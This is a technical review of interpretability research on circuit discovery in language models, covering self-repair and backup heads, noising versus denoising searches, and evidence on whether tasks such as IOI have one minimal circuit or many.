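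"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" focused on the 2% of tokens where each attention head had its largest direct effect. When many of the heads in later layers were ablated, the rest of the model compensated for the loss, which is called self-repair. This was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head improved its prediction.

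Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair makes the problem less serious for circuit searches. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out even if ablation understates their effects. However, a search could misclassify borderline components, and repair may be complete on some narrow sets of prompts. Circuit researchers typically use such sets, so results averaged over ordinary text may understate the problem.

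### Different reasons a behavior survives

A behavior can survive an ablation even if no other component can perform the ablated component's function. The table uses simple numbers to show what happens after ablating component a.

| Case | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts active in parallel | a = 1, b = 1, output capped at 1 | b = 1 | 0 |
| Backup | a = 1, b = 0 | b = 1 | 0 |
| Opposing part | a = 1, n = −0.7, output 0.3 | n = 0, output 0 | 0.3 instead of 1 |
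| Normalization | (9 + 1) / 1 = 10 | 9 / 0.95 = 9.47 | 0.53 instead of 1 |

In the first two cases, b can replace a, so there is more than one minimal set. In the other two, nothing replaces a, but a single ablation understates its effect. Researchers can tell the cases apart by recording the other parts' outputs and the normalization factor before and after the ablation.

In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated redundancy between parts active in parallel in a large language model. When several parts have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so ablating any one of them causes a measurable loss.

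The backup heads in IOI may not exist specifically as backups. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names on ordinary text. They suggest that the first head able to do a job does it and signals that the job is done. If an ablation removes that head, the signal never arrives and a later head does the job instead. In support of this, the backup heads began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the idea doesn't apply to every job.

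Before computing the logits, a transformer normalizes the residual stream by dividing it by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. How often the stream shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the stream on every token they examined, while replacing the head's output with values from other text shrank it on 91% of tokens.

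Most of the backup behavior in IOI isn't caused by normalization. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalization factors fixed, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their increase in importance.

Some later components partly cancel what earlier ones add. Ablating the earlier component also removes the signal that triggers the cancellation, so the net loss is small. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, but lower it less after an ablation. Their 70% figure therefore includes both this effect and compensation by attention layers. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the effect to a few neurons, which differed between prompts.

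This kind of opposition is common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, their contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the IOI results.

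Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are usually opposing parts. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carry much of the answer, then varied that signal from its normal strength, through zero, to its opposite. Of the 81 later neurons and directions they tested, 68 changed linearly with the signal, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise. Of those 68, 52 contributed more as the signal weakened. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed linearly, and all seven contributed more as the signal weakened.

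These results are good evidence that the response is gradual and already present before the ablation, but they don't rule out the heads acting as substitutes. A head that contributes more as the name movers weaken can still supply the answer without them, so a search has to consider it.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalization, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The figures measure different things, and reversing a signal may shrink the residual stream less than removing it does.

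### What noising and denoising find at each gate

Chen and colleagues' work on AND, OR and ADDER gates bases a search method on the difference between noising and denoising. Suppose a gate has two inputs and feeds directly into the output. The table shows the gate's value before and after changing one input.

| Gate | Ablate one input, starting clean | Restore one input, starting ablated | Found by |
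|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Noising |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | Denoising |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 | Both |

Redundancy can hide all the inputs to an OR gate from methods that score each edge separately, such as EAP. A greedy search such as ACDC does slightly better because it keeps one of the inputs. Similarly, greedy denoising finds one input to an AND gate.

Chen and colleagues search once with noising and once with denoising. They label edges found only by noising as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges. The two searches need to produce circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit is too small to include, and the method will mislabel them as AND edges.

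Noising and denoising evidence can be combined to build a single circuit. The combined versions of ACDC and EAP add each edge's noising and denoising scores, while the combined version of Edge Pruning trains two sets of gates and averages them. This takes at most twice as much computation as the original search.

They checked the gate labels on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small by removing one or both of a pair of edges into the same component. The table gives an example of the remaining effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, for each type of gate.

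| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02–0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32–0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one OR edge has little effect partly because the researchers chose edges that noising had already missed. The loss after removing both is more informative because it shows that the edges matter. However, this test can't distinguish parts active in parallel from backups, since both cases give the same outputs.

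In the IOI circuit, OR edges into the same head usually come from heads with the same known role, such as several induction heads that feed an S-inhibition head. AND edges tend to come from heads with different roles.

The combined circuits did better on the removal test. The table shows the model's accuracy on IOI after removing a 1,000-edge circuit, so lower is better.

| Method | Noising only | Denoising only | Combined |
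|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Most of the improvement came from denoising, but the circuits found by denoising alone were much less faithful because they lacked inputs to AND gates. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising, and more faithful with EAP.

The analysis is less reliable when one gate feeds another. In the toy model, a and b form an OR gate whose output feeds an AND gate with c. Testing components one at a time therefore finds neither a nor b, even with both noising and denoising.

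Suppose the output requires c and at least one of a and b. A greedy search can find a and b if it restores components in the right order. It starts with everything ablated and restores each component in turn, undoing the restoration only if the output changes. If it restores c first, the output doesn't change, so it leaves c restored. Restoring a or b then changes the output, and the search finds both. If it restores a and b first, neither changes the output, and it finds only c. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that greedy search can miss OR gates beneath AND gates for this reason. Their framework also leaves out other gates, such as XOR.

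### Problems with counterfactual tests of cause

Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of cause, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller uses examples from philosophy to show where this idea fails.

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither throw passes the test of whether removing it changes the outcome. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to parts of a model that are active in parallel. If Suzy's rock instead arrives first, it breaks the bottle before Billy's can. This is preemption, and Mueller gives backup heads as an example.

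Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. If it compensates fully, ablating either the first cause or the backup alone leaves the output unchanged. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes this failure for both kinds of case.

That paper also describes a solution from Joseph Halpern's work on causation, which is to hold part of the situation fixed during the test. In the second example, Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Gong and colleagues did much the same when they held the backup heads at their usual outputs. This doesn't help when parts are active in parallel, because b can still replace a when held at its usual value of 1, so researchers have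 to ablate both.

Counterfactual dependence also isn't always transitive. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component might add 1 to the output and cause a later component to subtract 1. The first component affects the second, and the second affects the output, but ablating the first leaves the output unchanged.

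A chain of important edges doesn't prove that its first component matters to the output. But a search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can miss how the model builds its intermediate steps. Marks and colleagues found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit had no edges leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target and found a chain of features that detect specific numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Including every such local connection would make the circuit too large to interpret, so Mueller suggests prioritizing the ones that explain the most.

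### Ways to find the missing parts

The most direct remedy is to ablate components in groups. In the toy model, testing every pair shows that removing a and b together breaks the output. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is few enough to test, but testing pairs can't reveal a group of three interchangeable heads. Testing every subset would reveal any group, but the result would hold only for the chosen ablation method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests all subsets of small groups of neurons and finds that the results of zero ablation and resampling disagree completely for the same neurons.

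Another approach is to remove the circuit that a search has found and search again. In the toy model, however, removing {a, c} takes away c, which b needs, so the second search finds nothing. If only a is removed, the second search finds {b, c}. Researchers therefore need to remove the part that might have a substitute and leave the shared parts in place.

Gong and colleagues' method, CoAx, measures how much each remaining component's effect grows after the researcher removes a chosen set of components. In the toy model, removing a increases the effect of ablating b from 0 to 1. The effect of ablating c stays at 1, and that of ablating d stays at 0. Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for each component separately in the intact model can always distinguish a fully inactive backup from an irrelevant component.

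One experiment on IOI removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Running the gradient-based method AtP* before and after the removal did almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from comparing the two runs rather than from CoAx's particular score.

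Adding CoAx's top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups cut the gap between how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers from 0.47 to 0.24. On eight other models, heads chosen by CoAx improved circuits more than random heads did. But they beat a stronger baseline, adding the next most important heads of the same type, on only five of the eight.

A search that uses Shapley values doesn't have to choose what to remove first, because it averages each component's effect over every order in which the components could be restored. In the toy model, c scores 2/3, a and b score 1/6 each, and d scores 0, so all three useful components get a positive score. Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2020, applies this method to neurons. Computing exact values requires testing every subset, so researchers usually estimate them by sampling.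 Large groups of duplicates are still hard to detect because they split the credit. If a were absent and ten components could each replace it, each of the ten would score only 1/110.

The table compares the number of runs for n components on one pair of prompts.

| Remedy | Runs | With 144 heads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising and denoising one at a time | 2n | 288 | Duplicates that also need another part |
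| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 10,296 | Groups of three or more duplicates |
| CoAx after removing s components | 2(n − s) + 2 | 284 if s = 3 | Backups for components outside the removed set |
| r greedy passes, removing parts between them | rn | 432 if r = 3 | Duplicates that need a removed part |
| Shapley values from m random orders | About mn | 14,400 if m = 100 | Members of large groups, which get low scores |
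| Every subset | 2ⁿ | About 2 × 10⁴³ | Nothing, under the chosen ablation |

For most models, a practical approach is to run a greedy search, then remove small groups of the components it found and look for other components whose effects grow. A greedy search is a better starting point than a ranking of components by their individual effects, which may miss every member of a redundant group and leave none of them to remove.

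Finding the duplicates also lets researchers choose between circuits that look equally good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs A OR B, where A and B both copy the input. If smaller circuits are preferred, {A} and {B} tie. Checking how each circuit responds to changes in single components selects {A, B} instead, as does the completeness formula. According to the paper, working out which interventions would settle the choice in larger networks is still an open problem.

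## Whether real models have one minimal set or many

Toy models with several minimal sets are easy to build. A trained network has only one subset-minimal set if the components common to every sufficient set are sufficient by themselves, but nobody can test every set in a language model. The evidence comes from exhaustive tests of tiny networks and repeated searches in larger ones.

### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

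In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute logic functions. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR. They ran every possible circuit in this network with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that gave the right output every time. Some of these circuits contain unnecessary parts, so fewer than 85 are minimal.

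They then asked what each circuit computes. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A". To interpret a circuit, they assigned a logic gate to each neuron and checked that the neuron's activations matched the gate's output. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

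They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for neurons that carried the intermediate values. A match counted only if changing an intermediate value in the network had the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 matches.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer interpretations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also finds more equivalent circuits in wider networks, but only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

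A larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, was too big to search completely, so Méloux and colleagues searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each. They found 3,209 working circuits there. Combining any of these with the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. But these circuits differ only in a very small part of the network.

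### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits in GPT-2 small by penalizing overlap. They first used DiscoGP, the method that trains a gate on every edge, to find a standalone circuit R. They then searched again with an extra term in the loss,

(1/|E|) × Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R,

where |E| is the number of edges in the graph and σ(lₑ) is the probability that the gate on edge e is open. Reusing an edge from the first circuit therefore costs more than using a new one.

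On IOI, this produced the two fully accurate circuits mentioned earlier. They have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. On seven sets of grammar prompts and the Docstring task, each pair of circuits had an IoU of 5% to 11%, and the circuits' accuracies were at least 91%.

The penalty explains only part of the difference. Without it, two IOI runs with different random seeds had an IoU of just 18.5%.

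The two low-overlap circuits overlap more when compared by component, with an IoU of 64.2%. But each uses about 70% of the model's components, so random selections of the same sizes would have an IoU of about 54%. The shared components are therefore weak evidence that the circuits work in the same way.

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalized search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The researchers see this as evidence against a common core, but two of their other results suggest one exists. The number of shared edges fell to 11 by the 16th run and stayed there through the 20th. With only those 11 edges, the model still solved more than 90% of the prompts, so the other edges in each circuit add only the last few percentage points of accuracy.

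### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched all the subsets of the 11 shared edges and found a circuit with only three, which form a chain:

input → first MLP block → value input of head 7 in layer 10 → output.

With everything else set to zero, this circuit chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

The circuit may work through a shortcut. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. The circuit has no edges into the head's query or key, so the head can't attend selectively and probably gives every position equal weight. In the standard example, "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. That would be enough to predict "Mary" without the name mover heads that copy the answer in the full model.

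Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But removing any two of the three edges makes the model fail, so each pair is a blocking set. If the test were monotonic, every sufficient circuit would have to contain at least two of them.

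Zero ablation isn't always monotonic, but the search results are consistent with this. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. It did find accurate circuits without them when run separately on ABBA and BABA prompts, which put the two names in different orders. So these edges may be necessary only for a circuit that has to handle both orders.

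Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the sharp drop after removing a second is hard to explain. An accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually picks the wrong name.

### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect several circuits. They assume the model is approximately linear, so each edge adds a fixed amount to the output on each prompt. Different sets of edges can then produce the same total, just as 1 + 4 = 2 + 3.

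For example, suppose a model has 20 edges, each contributing between −1 and 1 on one prompt. There are 184,756 circuits with 10 edges, and the contributions in each circuit add up to between −10 and 10. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 leaves 2,001 possible totals, so at least 93 circuits must share a rounded total.

In general, for circuits with s edges, the number of possible rounded totals is at most

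(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

where B is the largest contribution an edge can make, δ is the rounding step, and D is the number of outputs to match across all prompts. The upper brackets mean rounding up. If enough circuits share a rounded total, at least two must have few edges in common. If the model also favors its answer by a wide enough margin, small differences in output won't change that answer.

The guarantee weakens as the number of prompts grows, because D is an exponent. With two prompts, the 20-edge example has about 4 million possible pairs of totals but only 184,756 circuits, so no two circuits have to match. For GPT-2 small, which has about 10¹⁹³⁷ circuits with 1,000 edges, the guarantee disappears at about 590 prompts if B is as large as δ and each prompt has one output to match.

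A more serious limitation is that the counting argument shows only that two circuits match each other, so both could be wrong. The theorem assumes that the circuits stay close to the full model. It also leaves out normalization and assumes that an edge's contribution doesn't depend on which other edges are present. This independence is doubtful for a circuit that leaves out 96% of the edges. The argument makes it plausible that a large model has several circuits for a task, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 does.

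### How much the search method matters

Other search methods also give different circuits from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI several times, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. With interchange ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every run.

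They also ran EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in the names. The circuits changed even though the task was the same, and their IoU fell as the researchers kept more edges. But EAP's circuits performed poorly, so some of the variation could come from inaccurate scores.

Edge Pruning gives the clearest evidence that the choice of test matters. Chen and colleagues trained one group of IOI circuits only to choose the right name and another to match the model's full output distribution.

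| Training goal | Average edges | Accuracy | Edges in every run | Lowest IoU between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name | 320 | 98.7% | 35 | 0.064 |
| Match the whole distribution | 499 | 97.0% | 226 | 0.340 |

The Docstring task shows the same pattern, with a lowest IoU of 0.109 for the first goal and 0.344 for the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the whole distribution forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task. Those edges could explain some of the added overlap. But a circuit that only has to score one name above another can also use shortcuts that the stricter goal would rule out.

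### Different circuits for common and rare words

Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits correspond to differences in what the model does. They used a copying task in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears early in the prompt, and the model must continue a later "A B C" with "D". They divided words into four groups by how often they appear in the training data, and added a control group that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five groups in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

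The circuits differed, but word frequency explained little of the difference. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the same group had an average IoU of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for different groups. Only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs for a group. Even so, across the five models, circuits worked about as well on prompts from another run of the same group as on prompts from their own run.

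The researchers also examined edges that ACDC selected for only one group. In Pythia-1.4B, adding these edges to the edges common to all five groups raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the group they were selected for and by 73.3 points on the others. In every model, the gain on the other groups was at least 81% of the gain on the original group, so the edges that looked specialized were useful for both common and rare words.

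Complete circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the other way around. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, which had more edges. Subject–verb agreement didn't show this pattern, and circuits there generally transferred well between frequency groups.

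In another test, they copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one group into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time. This worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the model represents the answer the same way for common and rare words, but not that it computes the answer the same way.

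Makou and colleagues also compared two ways of testing a circuit. The strict test keeps only the selected edges, while the looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a circuit contains only the edge from head A to head B, the looser test also lets A send its output to every other component that normally reads it.

For the edges common to all five groups, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. This test can make an insufficient set look almost as good as the full model. It can also hide differences between circuits, since two with different edges but the same components become identical under it.

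To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for different rules had an average IoU of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

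This control shows that the transfer test can detect mechanisms that handle different inputs, but not two mechanisms that both handle every input, because a circuit for either would transfer perfectly. The frequency results are therefore good evidence against separate mechanisms for common and rare words, but they don't prove that the model has only one copying mechanism.

### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

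In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz studied which neurons can change a model's answer. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is "Scar", but the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz recorded neuron activations while the model answered the simpler question of who the main character is, then copied 12 of them into the run on the original question. The model often answered "Simba" instead. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

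Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question and looked for separate groups that could each make the model prefer the wrong answer. The table counts only questions where copying all 12 neurons had this effect.

| Model | Questions with two separate groups | Size of smallest group, across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
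| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Such groups were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, and for 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is only suggestive.

Simple addition could explain the pattern. Suppose that copying each of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons can change the answer, so three separate groups of four would each work. If the lead is 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Only the size of the lead differs between the two cases.

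The measured effects were close to additive. The sum of the individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, although combined effects were about 20% smaller than that sum. The groups therefore aren't necessarily separate mechanisms.

These groups are also not sufficient circuits in the usual sense, because the rest of the model kept running normally. They are minimal only among the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, so a different set of candidates could contain smaller groups.

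### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) report apparently contrary evidence in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They studied how models predict whether a sentence continues with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" suggests a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" suggests "storm". They used EAP-IG to find circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

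They then removed each circuit and searched the rest of the model for another. None of the new circuits had a faithfulness above 0.0005. When they removed only the 20 highest-scoring edges, no circuit in the remaining graph exceeded 0.06. Removing any of the other groups of 20 high-scoring edges they tested left faithfulness at 0.58 or higher.

This is strong evidence of a bottleneck, but not of a unique circuit. Removing the top 20 edges lowered the full model's faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06 before the new search began, so there was almost nothing left to find. Removing a whole circuit can also remove parts that an alternative circuit needs, as it does in the toy model.

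One of the most important connections, from the input to the first MLP block, is also the first edge in Chen and colleagues' three-edge IOI circuit. If most later components rely on that block, many different circuits could share this connection, and removing it would disable them all.

Punzo and colleagues also found stable circuits, with IoUs of 0.8 to 1.0 across three samples of prompts. But this doesn't rule out alternatives, since the samples came from the same set of templates, and EAP-IG's circuits can change when prompts are paraphrased. EAP-IG can also keep returning the same edges even if others would work. A better test would penalize overlap, as Chen and colleagues did, or remove only edges that might have substitutes. Punzo and colleagues note that a backup might be spread over many edges or appear only with a different search goal or different prompts.

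### One mechanism or several

When two circuits for the same task have little overlap, the model may have two mechanisms, the circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism, or the test may be too weak to reject a circuit that works differently from the model.

If a model has two independent mechanisms, removing one should leave the other working. But when Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two IOI circuits, the rest of the model was only 46.2% accurate, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Removing the second circuit lowered accuracy to 45.8%. Both circuits may depend on some of the 96 edges they share, or the edges outside the circuits may interfere once one circuit is removed.

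DiscoGP trains its circuits so that the rest of the model performs at chance without them, so it may select edges whose removal is unusually damaging. But the result weighs against Chen and colleagues' interpretation that the model has several independent ways of doing the task. Makou and colleagues point out that showing this kind of redundancy would require targeted ablation of several circuits. Researchers could disable each of two circuits separately, leaving any shared parts in place, and then disable both together.

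A single mechanism can be described by many different sets of edges. Suppose that ten edges each add the same amount to an output, and any five are enough for the right answer. There are 252 circuits with five of these edges, and some pairs share no edges, but it would be natural to describe all ten edges as one mechanism. Similarly, if component A sends a signal to C both directly and through B, one circuit could include the direct route and another the route through B.

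The results for common and rare words fit this explanation well. The circuits varied between runs, but they shared many of the heads known to copy repeated sequences. In Pythia-1B, every head that Makou and colleagues classified as an induction head was common to all five groups. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also finds that simplifying the task can leave a network with one causal pathway but more redundant circuits. The number of circuits is therefore a poor measure of the number of mechanisms.

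Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues treat explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, while someone interested only in the algorithm would count them as one. But the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied also matched different algorithms, so counting locations separately doesn't explain all of the ambiguity.

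A weak test makes the ambiguity worse. The three-edge IOI circuit may just count names, and an accuracy score can't distinguish this from the copying that Wang and colleagues described. Stricter tests let fewer circuits pass, but they don't necessarily leave only one. Even when Edge Pruning had to match the whole output distribution, the circuits from some pairs of runs had an IoU of only 0.34.

Current evidence for IOI best fits a small set of important edges plus many others that can replace one another. There is much weaker evidence that language models contain several complete, independent mechanisms for the same task.

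### What to report instead of one circuit

Researchers can summarize several circuits by reporting the edges that appear in all of them, in most of them, or in at least one. These summaries can differ greatly in size and performance, so each needs its own test.

Keeping only the edges common to every circuit gives the shortest list. For IOI, the 11 shared edges were more than 90% accurate. On the copying task in Pythia-1.4B, however, the edges common to all five groups had 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, because they left out the parts of the mechanism where the search selected different edges each time.

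Makou and colleagues got much better results by keeping edges that appeared in at least three of the five groups. In the four larger models, these edges recovered at least 99% of the gap between the smaller core and the full circuit. But a majority vote can discard substitutes that each appear in only a few runs.

The union is better for finding possible substitutes, but it can become very large. Chen and colleagues' 20 IOI circuits together contain 23% of the model's edges, and the last run added 141 new ones. Some may be useful substitutes, while others may be edges that the search failed to remove.

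A more informative report would describe the whole family of circuits, including each circuit's score, how often each edge appeared, and a rule for which parts can replace one another, such as "c and (a or b)" in the toy model. For a large model, researchers may only be able to work out such rules for the few components that matter most.

Yavuz recommends reporting the size of the groups that change an answer and how strongly the model favored its original answer. He also recommends comparing the results of zeroing activations with the results of copying in activations from other questions. Zeroing 12 neurons weakened the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, but copying in their activations from other questions barely changed it. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

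How much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants to predict or control a model may only need an explanation that lets them do it reliably. When uniqueness does matter, they don't think choosing the smallest circuit is a good way to decide between explanations, since a completely different one might need only one more neuron. An auditor has a stronger reason to look for alternatives, because finding one harmless circuit doesn't rule out a harmful one that produces the same answers.
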